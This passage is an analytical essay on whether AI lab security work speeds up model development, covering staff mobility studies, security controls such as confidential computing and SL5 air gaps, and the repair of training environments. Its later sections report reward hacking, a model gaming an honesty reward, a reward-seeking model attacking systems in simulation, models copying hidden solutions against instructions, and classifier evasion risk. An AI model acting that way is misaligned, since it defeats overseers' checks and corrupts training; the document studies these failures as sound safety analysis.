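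After the move, the hiring firm's use of the recruit's earlier ideas rose by about 202%. The absolute numbers are small. On average, a firm cited a given patent 0.0140 times a year before the move and 0.0396 times after it.

Singh and Agrawal also found that the recruit herself accounted for almost half of the increase in citations, while inventors who had not collaborated with her accounted for only a third. Her share stayed high for years, although they had expected it to shrink as colleagues picked up her knowledge. Much of the effect therefore came from the recruit using her own ideas at the new firm, and the other staff learned rather little. If labs are similar, a security engineer's knowledge will help a training team much more if she transfers to it than if she stays put and gives talks about her work.

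Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones to find out when a move is most likely to transfer knowledge. Transfer was more likely when the hiring firm depended less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was distant from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. The result on distant expertise seems to conflict with Cohen and Levinthal's view that people learn best from what is close to their own knowledge. Partial overlap between the engineer's knowledge and the firm's may explain it. A newcomer who knows only what her colleagues know can't teach them anything, but an engineer hired by a technology company will rarely know nothing about its field.

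A security engineer who joins a pretraining team and a researcher who joins the security team both bring distant expertise. But the engineer is moving into the core of the business, where Song and colleagues found knowledge transfer less likely, while the researcher is moving away from it. As far as the comparison holds, knowledge should travel more easily from research to security than the other way, which would make the lab safer without making its models any better.

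Patents show whether ideas travel but not whether the receiving firm benefits. In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012) used records linking Danish manufacturing firms to their workers and found that firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later. For an average firm, the gain was equivalent to 0.35% a year, so a firm with $1 billion of output would produce about $3.5 million more from the same inputs. The gains lasted several years and were larger when the new hires had more education, more skill and longer tenure. The tenure result makes it more likely that workers brought knowledge from their old jobs and not just general talent.

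A German study, *The productivity effects of worker mobility between heterogeneous firms*, found nearly the opposite. It ranked workplaces by median wage and found that productivity seemed to rise after a workplace hired from lower-ranked ones. These workers can't have brought better methods from a better employer. More likely, they were able people in the wrong job who left for a better one, which fits the finding that the effect came mainly from workers who hadn't been in their old job long. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, likewise found that the quality of inventors' work helped determine who moved. People who move are not a random sample, so some of what looks like knowledge transfer is the effect of hiring a good engineer.

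A lab would have the same trouble interpreting its own transfers. If a security engineer joins the training team and the next run goes better, the reason may be something she brought from security, or she may be an engineer who improves any team she joins. Singh and Agrawal, whose design is the most careful of these, say they haven't fully established causation either.

### Rotation within one company

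A firm that hires from a rival gets knowledge that nobody at the firm had before, but a transfer between teams only rearranges the people and knowledge the company already has. Any gain from a transfer has to come from combining two kinds of knowledge, either in one person or among people who work together.

Researchers have much less evidence about moving engineers between teams. Cohen and Levinthal describe how Japanese companies rotated R&D staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time. They took the length of these postings as a sign that brief exposure to another field is of little use. But they present rotation as a practice managers believed in, and don't measure its effects. They also cite a 1987 study by Clark and Fujimoto, which found that links between the groups working on a new product strongly influenced how fast the company developed it. Unlike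 security and training teams, those groups were all working on the same product.

The case for growing such knowledge inside the company is somewhat better. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm can't simply hire absorptive capacity, because much of an expert's usefulness comes from knowing the firm's own routines and problems. They pointed to research showing long delays before new technical staff fitted in. An engineer who has spent two years on a lab's security team already knows its code, its clusters and whom to ask, so she should be useful to the training team sooner than an equally good engineer from outside.

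### From a security engineer's knowledge to a better model

People who think that shared engineers make security work accelerate AI need three premises:

1. Security engineers acquire knowledge that is relevant to making models more capable.
2. They, or colleagues who learn from them, later apply it to capability work.
3. The lab would not have acquired that knowledge as soon without the security work.

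All the premises must hold for the same engineer, so the overall effect can be small even if each premise holds fairly often. In a hypothetical lab with 100 security engineers, suppose that 40 learn something relevant to training, 10 of those 40 later use it, and in 4 of those 10 cases the lab wouldn't have had the knowledge otherwise. The effect would then come from only four engineers, even though each step in the argument sounds reasonable.

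Whether the first premise holds depends on the job. Someone who manages login keys learns almost nothing about training, while someone who monitors a training cluster learns a lot. But she learns how the cluster behaves from the people who run it. If she later joins them, she brings back knowledge they already had, so the lab gains a competent engineer but no new ideas. Most of what security staff know about training systems must have come to them this way. The premise holds best for what security engineers discover themselves. For example, an engineer looking for intruders might trace a strange pattern of traffic that everyone else had ignored and find that it is wasting a tenth of the network's capacity.

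The second premise fails if security engineers stay in security, or if they don't pass on what they know. The patent evidence suggests that whether engineers move matters a good deal, because much of the effect in Singh and Agrawal's data came from the recruit's own work. Ideas may spread more easily inside a lab than between firms, but someone still has to recognise that a security technique applies to training, and the people best placed to do so have worked on both. The number of engineers who transfer each year would be a reasonable first measure of this premise, but AI developers don't appear to publish it.

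The third premise is the hardest to defend. An engineer who learns about training clusters by guarding them would have learned more about training, and sooner, by working on training. If she would otherwise have joined the training team, her time in security delayed her contribution to capability, and the knowledge she later brings from security has to make up for that delay. In the equation's terms, the lab gave up some M in the hope of a higher γ. A lab with money can also hire an infrastructure engineer directly, although the newcomer would need time to learn how the lab works.

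But some people would never have joined the training team directly. 80,000 Hours recommends information security to readers who want to reduce the risks from AI, and many of them would turn down a job that was plainly about building stronger models. If a few of them take security jobs and later move to training, because the work is interesting or because the lab needs them there, the lab gains engineers it couldn't have hired for training. This is probably the strongest version of the argument from shared engineers. It concerns recruitment more than knowledge, though, and someone taking a security job can largely prevent it by staying in security.

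On this evidence, learning by staff probably produces some capability gain, mostly through engineers who move to training infrastructure after working in security long enough to learn things their new colleagues don't know. The gain for pretraining research is likely to be much smaller. Neither estimate is based on data from an AI lab, and even the Danish manufacturers that hired from more productive firms gained only about a third of one percent a year on average.

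## Security controls that speed up or slow down model development

Security controls can change how fast a lab develops models, even if no engineer changes teams, because they alter the machines and software that everyone uses. Some of these changes also help researchers, but often any good engineering team could have made the same improvements without thinking about attackers. As with shared engineers, an improvement counts as a benefit of security only if the lab wouldn't otherwise have had it as soon.

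### Cleaning up internal services

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the results. The company cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and its internal services authenticate each other before communicating. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure configurations and some shared services, tightened the isolated environments where its workloads run, and expanded monitoring of individual machines.

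Most of these measures depend on an inventory of what is running and who uses it, although the list doesn't include one. Engineers need to find out which programs have a good reason to connect to the outside before they block outbound traffic by default, and they need to know who still uses a service before they can safely retire it. That knowledge is also useful outside security, because an engineer who knows what depends on a storage system can replace it with a faster one without crashing a training run.

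A lab that blocks outbound traffic has to keep its own copies of the software packages that many programs download from the internet when they start. Jobs then start even when an outside site is down, and every machine gets the same version, which makes experiments easier to repeat. But researchers who want to try a new package have to wait for someone to add it.

Each service verifies its identity with a cryptographic certificate when it connects to another. The control is meant to let the receiving service refuse connections from services it doesn't recognize, but it also lets that service record which program sent each request. These records make it easier to find and slow down the program behind an overload like the one OpenAI's agents caused on 4 July.

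Security and reliability both benefit from fewer components and known connections between them, but they conflict when something breaks. If the system that issues certificates fails, a secure service refuses every request, while a service designed mainly for reliability keeps accepting them. In a lab that checks identity everywhere, an expired certificate can therefore stop a training run on thousands of chips. Retiring a shared service can also backfire, because each team may then have to run its own.

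The evidence for a capability benefit is weak, because Anthropic describes its changes but gives no figures for outages or research speed before and after. Some benefit is likely, since old configurations cause problems for everyone. But a reliability team could have done nearly all of this work without a security motive. Security probably made the work a priority. Cleaning up old systems is easy to postpone, and Anthropic set strict criteria that teams had to meet before returning to their usual work. If the company would otherwise have retired the same services a year later, the benefit from security is one year of smoother running, minus the research that was delayed.

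### Writing systems software in Rust

The evidence is better for programming languages. C and C++ let a program write to the wrong part of its memory. If a program reserves space for 100 bytes and copies 120 into it, the last 20 overwrite whatever is stored next, and an attacker who controls those bytes may be able to take over the program. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of low-level software, prevents most such errors by either rejecting the code before it runs or stopping the program when it tries to write outside the reserved space.

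Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust to improve security. According to The Hacker News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024. Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that these vulnerabilities made up less than a fifth of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, against an industry norm of 70%. He also compared how quickly and how well Google's developers work in Rust and C++.

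| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before reviewers accept a change | About 20% fewer |
| Time a change spends in review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes that Google later had to withdraw | About a quarter of the C++ rate |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 0.2, against about 1,000 |

The last figure rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in roughly 5 million lines of Rust. Attackers and researchers have also had less time to search the Rust code. Even if they eventually found 100 flaws in it, the rate would be only 20 per million lines.

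The figures on speed are harder to interpret because Google did not assign languages to projects at random. Teams may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and stay with C++ when a change has to fit into older code. Changes to the new components would then get through review faster in any language. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size and counted only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write in both languages, so differences in engineers' ability alone probably don't explain Rust's advantage. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, since ten lines in an old audio driver can take longer to review than a hundred in a new tool.

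If early enthusiasts accounted for Rust's low rate of withdrawn changes, the rate should have risen as ordinary teams took up the language. It kept falling, even after developers were adding more Rust than C++. The choice of projects could still explain the low rate, since teams may keep choosing Rust for new components. Selection probably explains part of the difference in review time, but it would have to be very strong to explain the whole fourfold difference in withdrawn changes. A fairer test would follow the same engineers working on the same component before and after it is rewritten in Rust.

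An AI lab would gain less from Rust than Google did. Researchers write most model code in Python, which already prevents these errors, and use specialised languages for the heavy calculations on the chips. Rust is more useful for the surrounding software, such as programs that load data, schedule jobs and run sandboxes. Suppose a fifth of a lab's engineering time goes into such software and a fifth of that is code review. A 25% saving on review would then free 1% of engineering time. Avoiding withdrawn changes would save more, because one bad change can hold up several teams. But engineers would need time to learn Rust and rewrite old code. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains the large increase in Rust's review-time advantage between 2023 and 2024, so a lab new to the language probably wouldn't get the full saving in its first year.

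By his account, Google adopted Rust for security, and the gain in speed was a surprise. But now that Google has published its figures, a lab can adopt Rust for speed alone, whether or not it has a security team.

Android's memory allocator, Scudo, provides another control that helps with debugging. It surrounds some blocks of memory with forbidden areas, so a program that writes past the end of such a block crashes instead of silently corrupting other data. These areas made Google's one Rust flaw impossible to exploit and helped engineers find it, although unclear crash reports slowed them down. A lab might well prefer a crash to silent corruption, which could waste days of computing in a training run.

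### Encrypting computation on AI chips

Encryption can protect stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing removes most of this exposure. The processor encrypts its working memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. The processor and the GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI calculations, also encrypt the data they send one another. Before any sensitive data arrives, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The owner of the weights can check this record and withhold the weights if the machine has loaded anything unexpected.

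*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements on recent chips. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, ran models on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, first with confidential computing on and then off, and changed nothing else.

| Workload | Cost of the protection |
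|---|---|
| Serving from one GPU with standard software | 34% to 39% less output |
| Serving from one GPU with adapted software | Under 1% less output |
| Serving a large model from four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% less output |
| Serving it from eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% less output |
| Serving it from eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11% to 13% more time per step |
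| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

The GPUs calculate almost as fast as before, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each instruction that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, so when a model generates text on one GPU

*added time per step = instructions per step × about 12 microseconds*

In one test, a model took 4.51 milliseconds per step without protection. With protection, sending the software's roughly 185 instructions per step took about 2.3 milliseconds longer, which cut output by a third.

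Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of instructions so that the GPU can replay it on a single command. In a simplified test, recording cut the time that protection added to each step from 141% to 4%. With 16 simultaneous requests, recording more of the work cut the wait for the first piece of an answer by about 66%, whether protection was on or off.

Encryption thus gave engineers a strong reason to make an improvement that was worth making anyway. It also gave them a reason to use fewer GPUs, because splitting a model across fewer chips reduces the traffic they have to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid found that four GPUs still produced 94% as much as eight, so a lab that had been using eight could free half of them and lose little output. But these are ordinary optimisations, and a frontier developer with a team devoted to efficient serving has probably made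 them already. Other fixes, such as copying each new piece of text in the background, only recover speed lost to encryption.

Training is a harder case, because GPUs exchange far more data during training and software can't remove the delay from encrypting it. A slowdown of 11% to 13% would add 10 to 12 days to a 90-day run. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, while frontier training runs use thousands. With the protection on, a GPU can't send data straight to a GPU in another machine, so the data takes a slower route through both machines' processors. The slowdown for frontier training is therefore unknown but probably larger than their figures.

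Protection slows some parts of reinforcement learning more than others. It should add little delay when the model generates long attempts at a task, which takes up much of the time and resembles the serving tests with long answers. But the lab also has to repeatedly copy updated weights to the chips that generate the attempts. In one measurement, data moved from the processor to the GPU about 15 times more slowly with protection on. Copying 70 gigabytes of new weights to a chip this way would take 20 seconds instead of 1.4.

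Confidential computing also disables the detailed GPU timing and profiling tools that capability engineers rely on, because an attacker could use precise timings to infer what the chip is processing. To find out why a calculation is slow, engineers have to work on an unprotected machine, presumably with a less sensitive model, so the lab must maintain two setups.

Other measurements of the slowdown differ widely but point to data transfer as the cause. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, attributed most of the slowdown on the previous generation of chips to data transfer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that the newer B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but lost 13% to 27% of its output when serving models. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Differences in software and workload could explain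 most of this variation, as they did in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

All these figures come from companies that sell the chips or services based on them, as do those of Tinfoil (2026), which runs all its models under this protection. Vendors have good reason to tune their software until the performance loss is small, so their best results show what a lab could eventually achieve, and a lab's first month is likely to go worse. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly normal performance across 72 GPUs in the company's newer Vera Rubin system, but outsiders still need to test that claim.

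Confidential computing offers one capability benefit that ordinary engineering can't, which is access to more chips. A lab could use a data centre even if it doesn't trust the operator with its weights. If it would otherwise have gone without those chips, it gains all of their computing power minus the overhead. A lab that already trusts the companies hosting its models gets no extra chips and loses some computing power to the overhead.

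### Limiting how much data can leave

Because model weights are so large, a limit on outbound data helps protect them even against an intruder who has taken over a program that is allowed to read them. Encryption does not help much in that case. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version that covers only the measures a lab must plan years in advance, requires labs to keep their most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves". These are separate networks that data can leave only at a fixed maximum rate. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if the intruder controls the software inside and nobody notices the theft.

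*shortest time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound limit*

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights occupies 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. If outbound traffic were limited to one megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take 23 days. Text needs much less bandwidth. A token, the fragment of a word that a model produces at each step, takes up about four bytes. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, an eight-GPU machine running a large model produced at most about 6,000 tokens, or 24 kilobytes, per second. The same limit would therefore allow all the text from about 40 such machines through.

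A frontier developer has far more customers than 40 machines could serve. With 4,000 machines in one enclave, the limit on outgoing data would have to be about 100 megabytes per second, and an intruder could copy out the weights in under six hours. The lab could divide its machines among 100 enclaves with separate limits, but an intruder who got into several of them could take a different part of the model from each. The control therefore works best for models that only a lab's own staff use and worst for popular products.

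Better compression, a capability advance, also weakens limits on outbound data. Developers often store weights with fewer bits for serving, because a smaller model fits on fewer chips and runs faster. The models that Asad and Grunseid tested used 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the hypothetical model shrinks to half a terabyte and could leave in less than six days instead of 23. A lab can't solve this by giving up compression, because the intruder could compress the weights before sending them and might be content with a slightly worse copy. Whenever compression improves, every lab that relies on such a limit has to lower it or accept that theft takes less time.

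The SL5 standard acknowledges that limiting outbound data works only if models are much larger than the output that has to leave. It suggests reducing that output, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers or summarising results inside the enclave. This does little to make the lab more efficient, since text takes little bandwidth anyway, and it inconveniences researchers who want to study the reasoning. The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, pointed out that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

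The standard would hinder training across several sites more. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, a lab may not connect two enclaves directly, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Machines that train one model together exchange updates constantly, so the lab would have to fit the whole run into a single site or use a method that needs much less communication. The standard lists this problem among its key open questions. Better low-communication methods would improve capabilities by letting a lab combine distant data centres, but developers already want them because it is hard to find enough power for a very large run in one place.

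Nobody appears to have measured how these limits affect research. The standard leaves labs to set the limits based on the size of their models and the attackers they expect.

### Air gaps and two-person approval

Under the SL5 standard, a lab would develop, train and run its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connections. Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for malicious content and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. The machines are in shielded buildings where wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned and at least two authorised people must always be present.

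Some of these controls could improve models. A second approver may notice that a colleague is about to delete the wrong copy of the weights, and screening may catch damaged or poisoned data before training. But a lab can get most of these benefits from ordinary code review and data filtering, without an air gap. Screening is also imperfect. According to the standard itself, the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

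These controls slow research considerably, particularly research that needs direct access to the weights. The standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, where all code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. In a hypothetical case, a researcher who sees the result of each change within minutes might try 40 ideas in a day, but only about four if every version took two hours to test and sign. Exploratory work usually depends on many quick attempts, which researchers can't always batch because each idea may depend on the result of the last.

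The air gap also apparently prevents a developer from selling online access to a model protected this way, because under the standard the network contains no publicly accessible components. In May 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a lab could run a finished model at SL5 at all. The 2026 standard allows this, but only for use within the protected network. For a company that relies on sales to fund its next model, this restriction could matter more than slower research. It could still sell access to less sensitive models, although customers usually want the best one.

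A lab can prepare for an air gap without immediately facing most of these drawbacks. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to labs' chief information security officers, suggests starting with steps that take a long time but barely disturb developers. Its deliberately simple examples include laying extra network cables and recording, with consent, which websites staff use. The website records would give the lab part of the inventory it needs to block outbound traffic, so the preparation may be useful even if the lab never builds the air gap.

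### What "productivity-optimised" means in the SL5 standard

The standard's summary calls for "productivity-optimised" security rules, but the document doesn't define the term. Judging by the requirements, it means putting the strictest controls around the weights and giving researchers more freedom elsewhere. Only systems that need direct access to sensitive weights belong in an enclave. On the rest of the air-gapped network, researchers may run code that hasn't passed full human review if it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. They can develop an idea quickly there and submit only the finished code to the enclave.

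The standard's main example of this freer work is automated AI research, in which a protected model writes experiments and other machines on the network run them. A lab that followed the standard would therefore give up online sales of its best model but could still use that model to develop the next one. This matters to anyone who supports strong security in the hope of gaining time, because the standard tries to preserve the use of AI most likely to speed up AI development.

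"Productivity-optimised" also means adapting government security practices instead of copying them. Thiergart argued that official security clearances take too long for AI companies, that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She also wanted labs to make their training systems radically simpler, since every extra component gives attackers another way in. A simpler system might be easier to debug and improve, but it might also lack features that make training fast. She presented its design as an unsolved problem.

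The standard identifies requirements that differ sharply from current practice or need years of preparation, but it doesn't estimate their financial cost or how much research time labs would lose. It focuses on requirements that a lab must start planning for now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, such as constructing secure buildings and buying suitable hardware. Chip makers have to design the required security features into their products before manufacturing begins, and according to the standard, it is uncertain whether such chips will be available in time.

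Code signing could either help or hinder capability work. AI chips in an enclave must refuse to run any code without a valid signature, down to the individual operations that make up a model's calculations. The standard suggests that labs might permit only "fused" operations, which combine several steps into one, after checking that they can't leak data. This could speed up stable production systems, because engineers already fuse operations to make models faster, and fewer separate instructions would also mean fewer of the 12-microsecond delays that Asad and Grunseid measured. But it could slow down experiments, because a researcher who invents a new operation would have to wait for someone to check it.

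According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their present path will probably automate much of AI research before they reach SL5, which makes this friction more important. An hour's wait for approval barely delays a human researcher who has other work to do, but it could delay much more work if thousands of AI agents needed the approval to start experiments. The lab could avoid this by automating the approvals too, but it would give up some of the protection.

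### The controls compared

| Control | Possible capability benefit | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories, retired services and verified identity | Fewer failures and easier upgrades, mostly from general engineering work that security brings forward | Migration work, delays for new software, jobs that stop when certificates expire | Anthropic lists the measures but gives no before-and-after figures |
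| Rust for systems software | Faster review and fewer withdrawn changes; a lab can now seek these without a security motive | Learning the language and rewriting old code | Detailed figures from Google, with similar changes and developers but no random assignment |
| Confidential computing | Use of chips at sites the lab wouldn't otherwise trust, a benefit specific to security | About 1% to 3% of output for well-tuned serving and nearly 40% for untuned; 11% to 13% more time for training on one machine; unknown across many machines | Controlled comparisons, but all from vendors |
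| Limits on outbound data | Small; perhaps more interest in training methods that need little communication | Divided serving systems, no direct links between enclaves, less data for researchers outside | The requirements of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and simple arithmetic; no measured effect on research |
| Two-person approval and air gaps | Some mistakes and bad data caught early, mostly achievable by ordinary review | Fewer experiments on the weights, slower import of data, no online sales of the protected model | Expert judgement and inference; no measured effect on research |

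## Training environments and models improved by defensive work

Air gaps, encryption and approval rules change the machines around a model, but defensive work can also change what the model is trained on. Closing loopholes in training tasks may make them better practice for the model. A lab that uses its models to find and repair security flaws may also gain new training tasks and a reason to use them.

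### How a training task goes wrong

A coding environment for reinforcement learning contains what a model needs to attempt a task and what the lab needs to grade the attempt. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) lists the usual parts: a software project and its dependencies, the commands that run the project's tests, and scripts that turn the results into a score. The model reads and edits the code and earns a reward if the tests pass.

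Labs often have a model attempt each task several times and then compare the attempts. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used a common version of this method to train a coding model to write safer code:

*advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a negative one.

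Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and scores 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. If a faulty test makes the task impossible, all eight attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Wang and colleagues discarded such groups of attempts, which keeps them out of the calculation but doesn't recover the computing power they used.

Now suppose that seven honest attempts fail and the eighth passes by tricking the tests. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest attempt about −0.4. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat and less likely to repeat whatever the honest attempts got right. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

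Tests can also reject good work. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same lead author, measured how often this happens. The researchers took real software projects that had once contained a security flaw, removed a feature and asked models to rewrite it. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. Security tests written by the projects' own maintainers rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, mostly because they required a detail of the original repair. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, they rejected every secure one. An AI system then wrote replacement tests that checked for the harm itself, regardless of how the code prevented it. These rejected 2.8% of secure solutions and caught as many insecure ones as the maintainers' tests did.

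### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged suspect ones, but a person had to rule on each flag. Problems had already slipped through in February, when the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced in April. The model had begun addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

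In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The freeze did not apply to training itself. One group rebuilt the underlying software and its review process, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks, misconfiguration and other faults. It reinstated these only after their owners had fixed them, and each had to pass a new review before it was used in another training run.

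If practice was spread evenly over the environments, and the 10% that were faulty taught the model nothing, repairing them would raise useful practice from 90 units to 100, a gain of about 11%. This estimate is rough because the faulty environments may have taught the model something useful, which would make the gain smaller, or done harm, which would make it larger.

| What the faulty 10% taught before repair | Useful practice before | Useful practice after | Gain |
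|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as a sound task | 95 | 100 | 5% |
| Nothing | 90 | 100 | 11% |
| Bad habits that cancelled an equal amount of good practice | 80 | 100 | 25% |

These gains are in the amount of useful practice, and a model with 11% more of it is probably less than 11% better. A lab may also use some environments far more than others, so 10% of the environments could account for 2% of the practice or 30%. Anthropic could have recovered most of the lost practice by deleting the faulty tasks and spending the time on sound ones, so most of the benefit came from finding the faults. Repairing the tasks added variety. However, for a month nobody could add new environments to the mix or improve old ones.

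Anthropic claims that the freeze improved the model's behaviour, but doesn't report any gain in capability. It tested the claim about behaviour by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model attacked other systems to raise its score. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

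*Training a misaligned reward seeker* calls its experiment a plausible proxy for a training run without Anthropic's quality control. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, since all 80 environments were open to cheating and an ordinary mix would contain many sound ones. Anthropic's summary compares how the models behaved but does not say whether the cheating model was a worse programmer.

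The *AuraForge* experiments come closer to measuring how better tasks affect skill. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on solutions that had passed the maintainers' tests, and a second copy on solutions that had passed the AI-written tests. The share of tasks on which the model wrote working code rose by 14.9 percentage points for the first copy and 19.7 for the second. Better tests may explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of more tasks, because the second copy's solutions came from a collection of 679 tasks and the first copy's from one of 347.

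### Was the freeze security work?

Security work, in the sense used so far, should still help if the model keeps trying to escape. Most of the freeze doesn't meet that standard. Rewriting a task so that cheating earns nothing makes a model less inclined to cheat, which is alignment work, and repairing a test that can't run is ordinary quality control. Neither would contain a model that kept trying to escape. Anthropic discusses the freeze alongside its alignment research, separately from its work on containment.

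Security engineers didn't produce most of the 11% benefit, though the timing could lead readers to credit all of it to Anthropic's company-wide security effort, which also began in April.

Security work and capability work overlap where a lab controls what the model can reach during a task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 coding tasks, recommends a filter on the commands the model may run. The filter protects the sandbox and stops the model from passing by sabotaging the tests.

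Models often take such opportunities. In *AuraForge*, Wang and colleagues ran 26 combinations of models and agent software in environments where the original solution was still accessible, and told the models not to look for it. The models found and used the solution in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs.

If half of all runs passed, including every run that copied the solution, almost a third of the rewarded runs would teach the model to find answers instead of working them out. Wang and colleagues responded by removing every copy of the solution they could find, blocking network access and running the final tests in an environment the model had never touched. These measures count as security controls because they work against a model that keeps looking for a copy, and they also keep the reward tied to solving the problem.

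This is a case of reuse, but Wang and colleagues built those controls to protect their training data, not because they feared a model would escape. A frontier developer's training team has the same motive, so security work deserves credit only for isolation that is better or arrives sooner than what the training team would have built itself. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal tests of hacking ability to stronger isolation. If it later uses the same isolation in training, security work will deserve some of the credit for the benefit.

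Security controls can also interfere with training. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects and stops attempts to break out of a test environment. Adding it to training environments was risky, because a model that scores better whenever the classifier misses an attempt may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic modified the classifier to reduce that risk and meanwhile paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so models couldn't train in them. At the end of August, some were still paused pending manual review or an updated version.

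The repairs also have to continue, because a lab that stopped after one clean-up would probably lose part of the gain as it added new environments. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer. In a follow-up on the July incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove bad environments.

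### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes work that fits the definition of security much better. By September 2026 the company was building what it calls a Defense Factory, in which AI agents continuously look for flaws in OpenAI's own software, confirm them and prepare repairs. It grew out of an emergency effort by more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas, who closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced all the repairs, and people still review the consequential ones.

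Agents can't confirm a flaw by reading code alone. They need a running copy of the affected service, with the right dependencies and settings, to check whether the flaw is real and whether a repair removes it without breaking anything else. Each run needs a new copy so that changes from one run don't affect the next. Setting up these copies became a bottleneck. When a test found no flaw, engineers had to determine whether the flaw was absent or the test hadn't run properly. The same problem makes some training tasks impossible.

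A confirmed flaw with a tested repair therefore contains nearly everything a coding environment needs: a working project, a problem to solve, and tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. OpenAI doesn't say that it trains models on this material. If it did train on it, its published figures would give some idea of the material's quality.

| OpenAI's measure | Figure | What it would mean for training |
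|---|---|---|
| Findings that duplicated others | 37% | These would add little new practice |
| Findings that agents reproduced in a running system | 19.5% | Only these would come with a working demonstration of the problem |
| False positives after that check | 0.81% | Few tasks would ask a model to repair something that wasn't broken |
| Repairs that OpenAI rolled back | 0.53% | Few model answers would be plainly wrong |
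| Issues whose proposed owner accepted them | 90.6% | Little direct use |

OpenAI reports these figures about itself and gives no totals. The second-to-last row counts only the bad repairs that someone noticed and withdrew, so the actual number may be higher.

The yield might be modest. Out of 1,000 findings, 630 would remain after removing duplicates. If the lab could reproduce 19.5% of those, it would have about 120 usable tasks. By comparison, *AuraForge* lists two public collections of ordinary coding tasks with roughly 32,000 and 50,000 entries. New security flaws are also plentiful outside the lab. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on a public register that gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone.

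Turning a public report of a flaw into a working environment takes the most work. Luo and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 24 hours of expert time per flaw. They built a system of AI agents that does it in 48 minutes on average. The agents reported success on 499 of 554 recent flaws, but 187 of those 499 failed a manual inspection, most often because the agents had built an imitation of the program instead of installing the real one. The Defense Factory starts with services that OpenAI runs and has its own reasons to reproduce faithfully, so its environments may be more realistic.

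If the training team would otherwise have built 1,000 such tasks by hand, these environments could save it at least 5,000 hours of expert time. The saving shrinks as agents get better at building environments.

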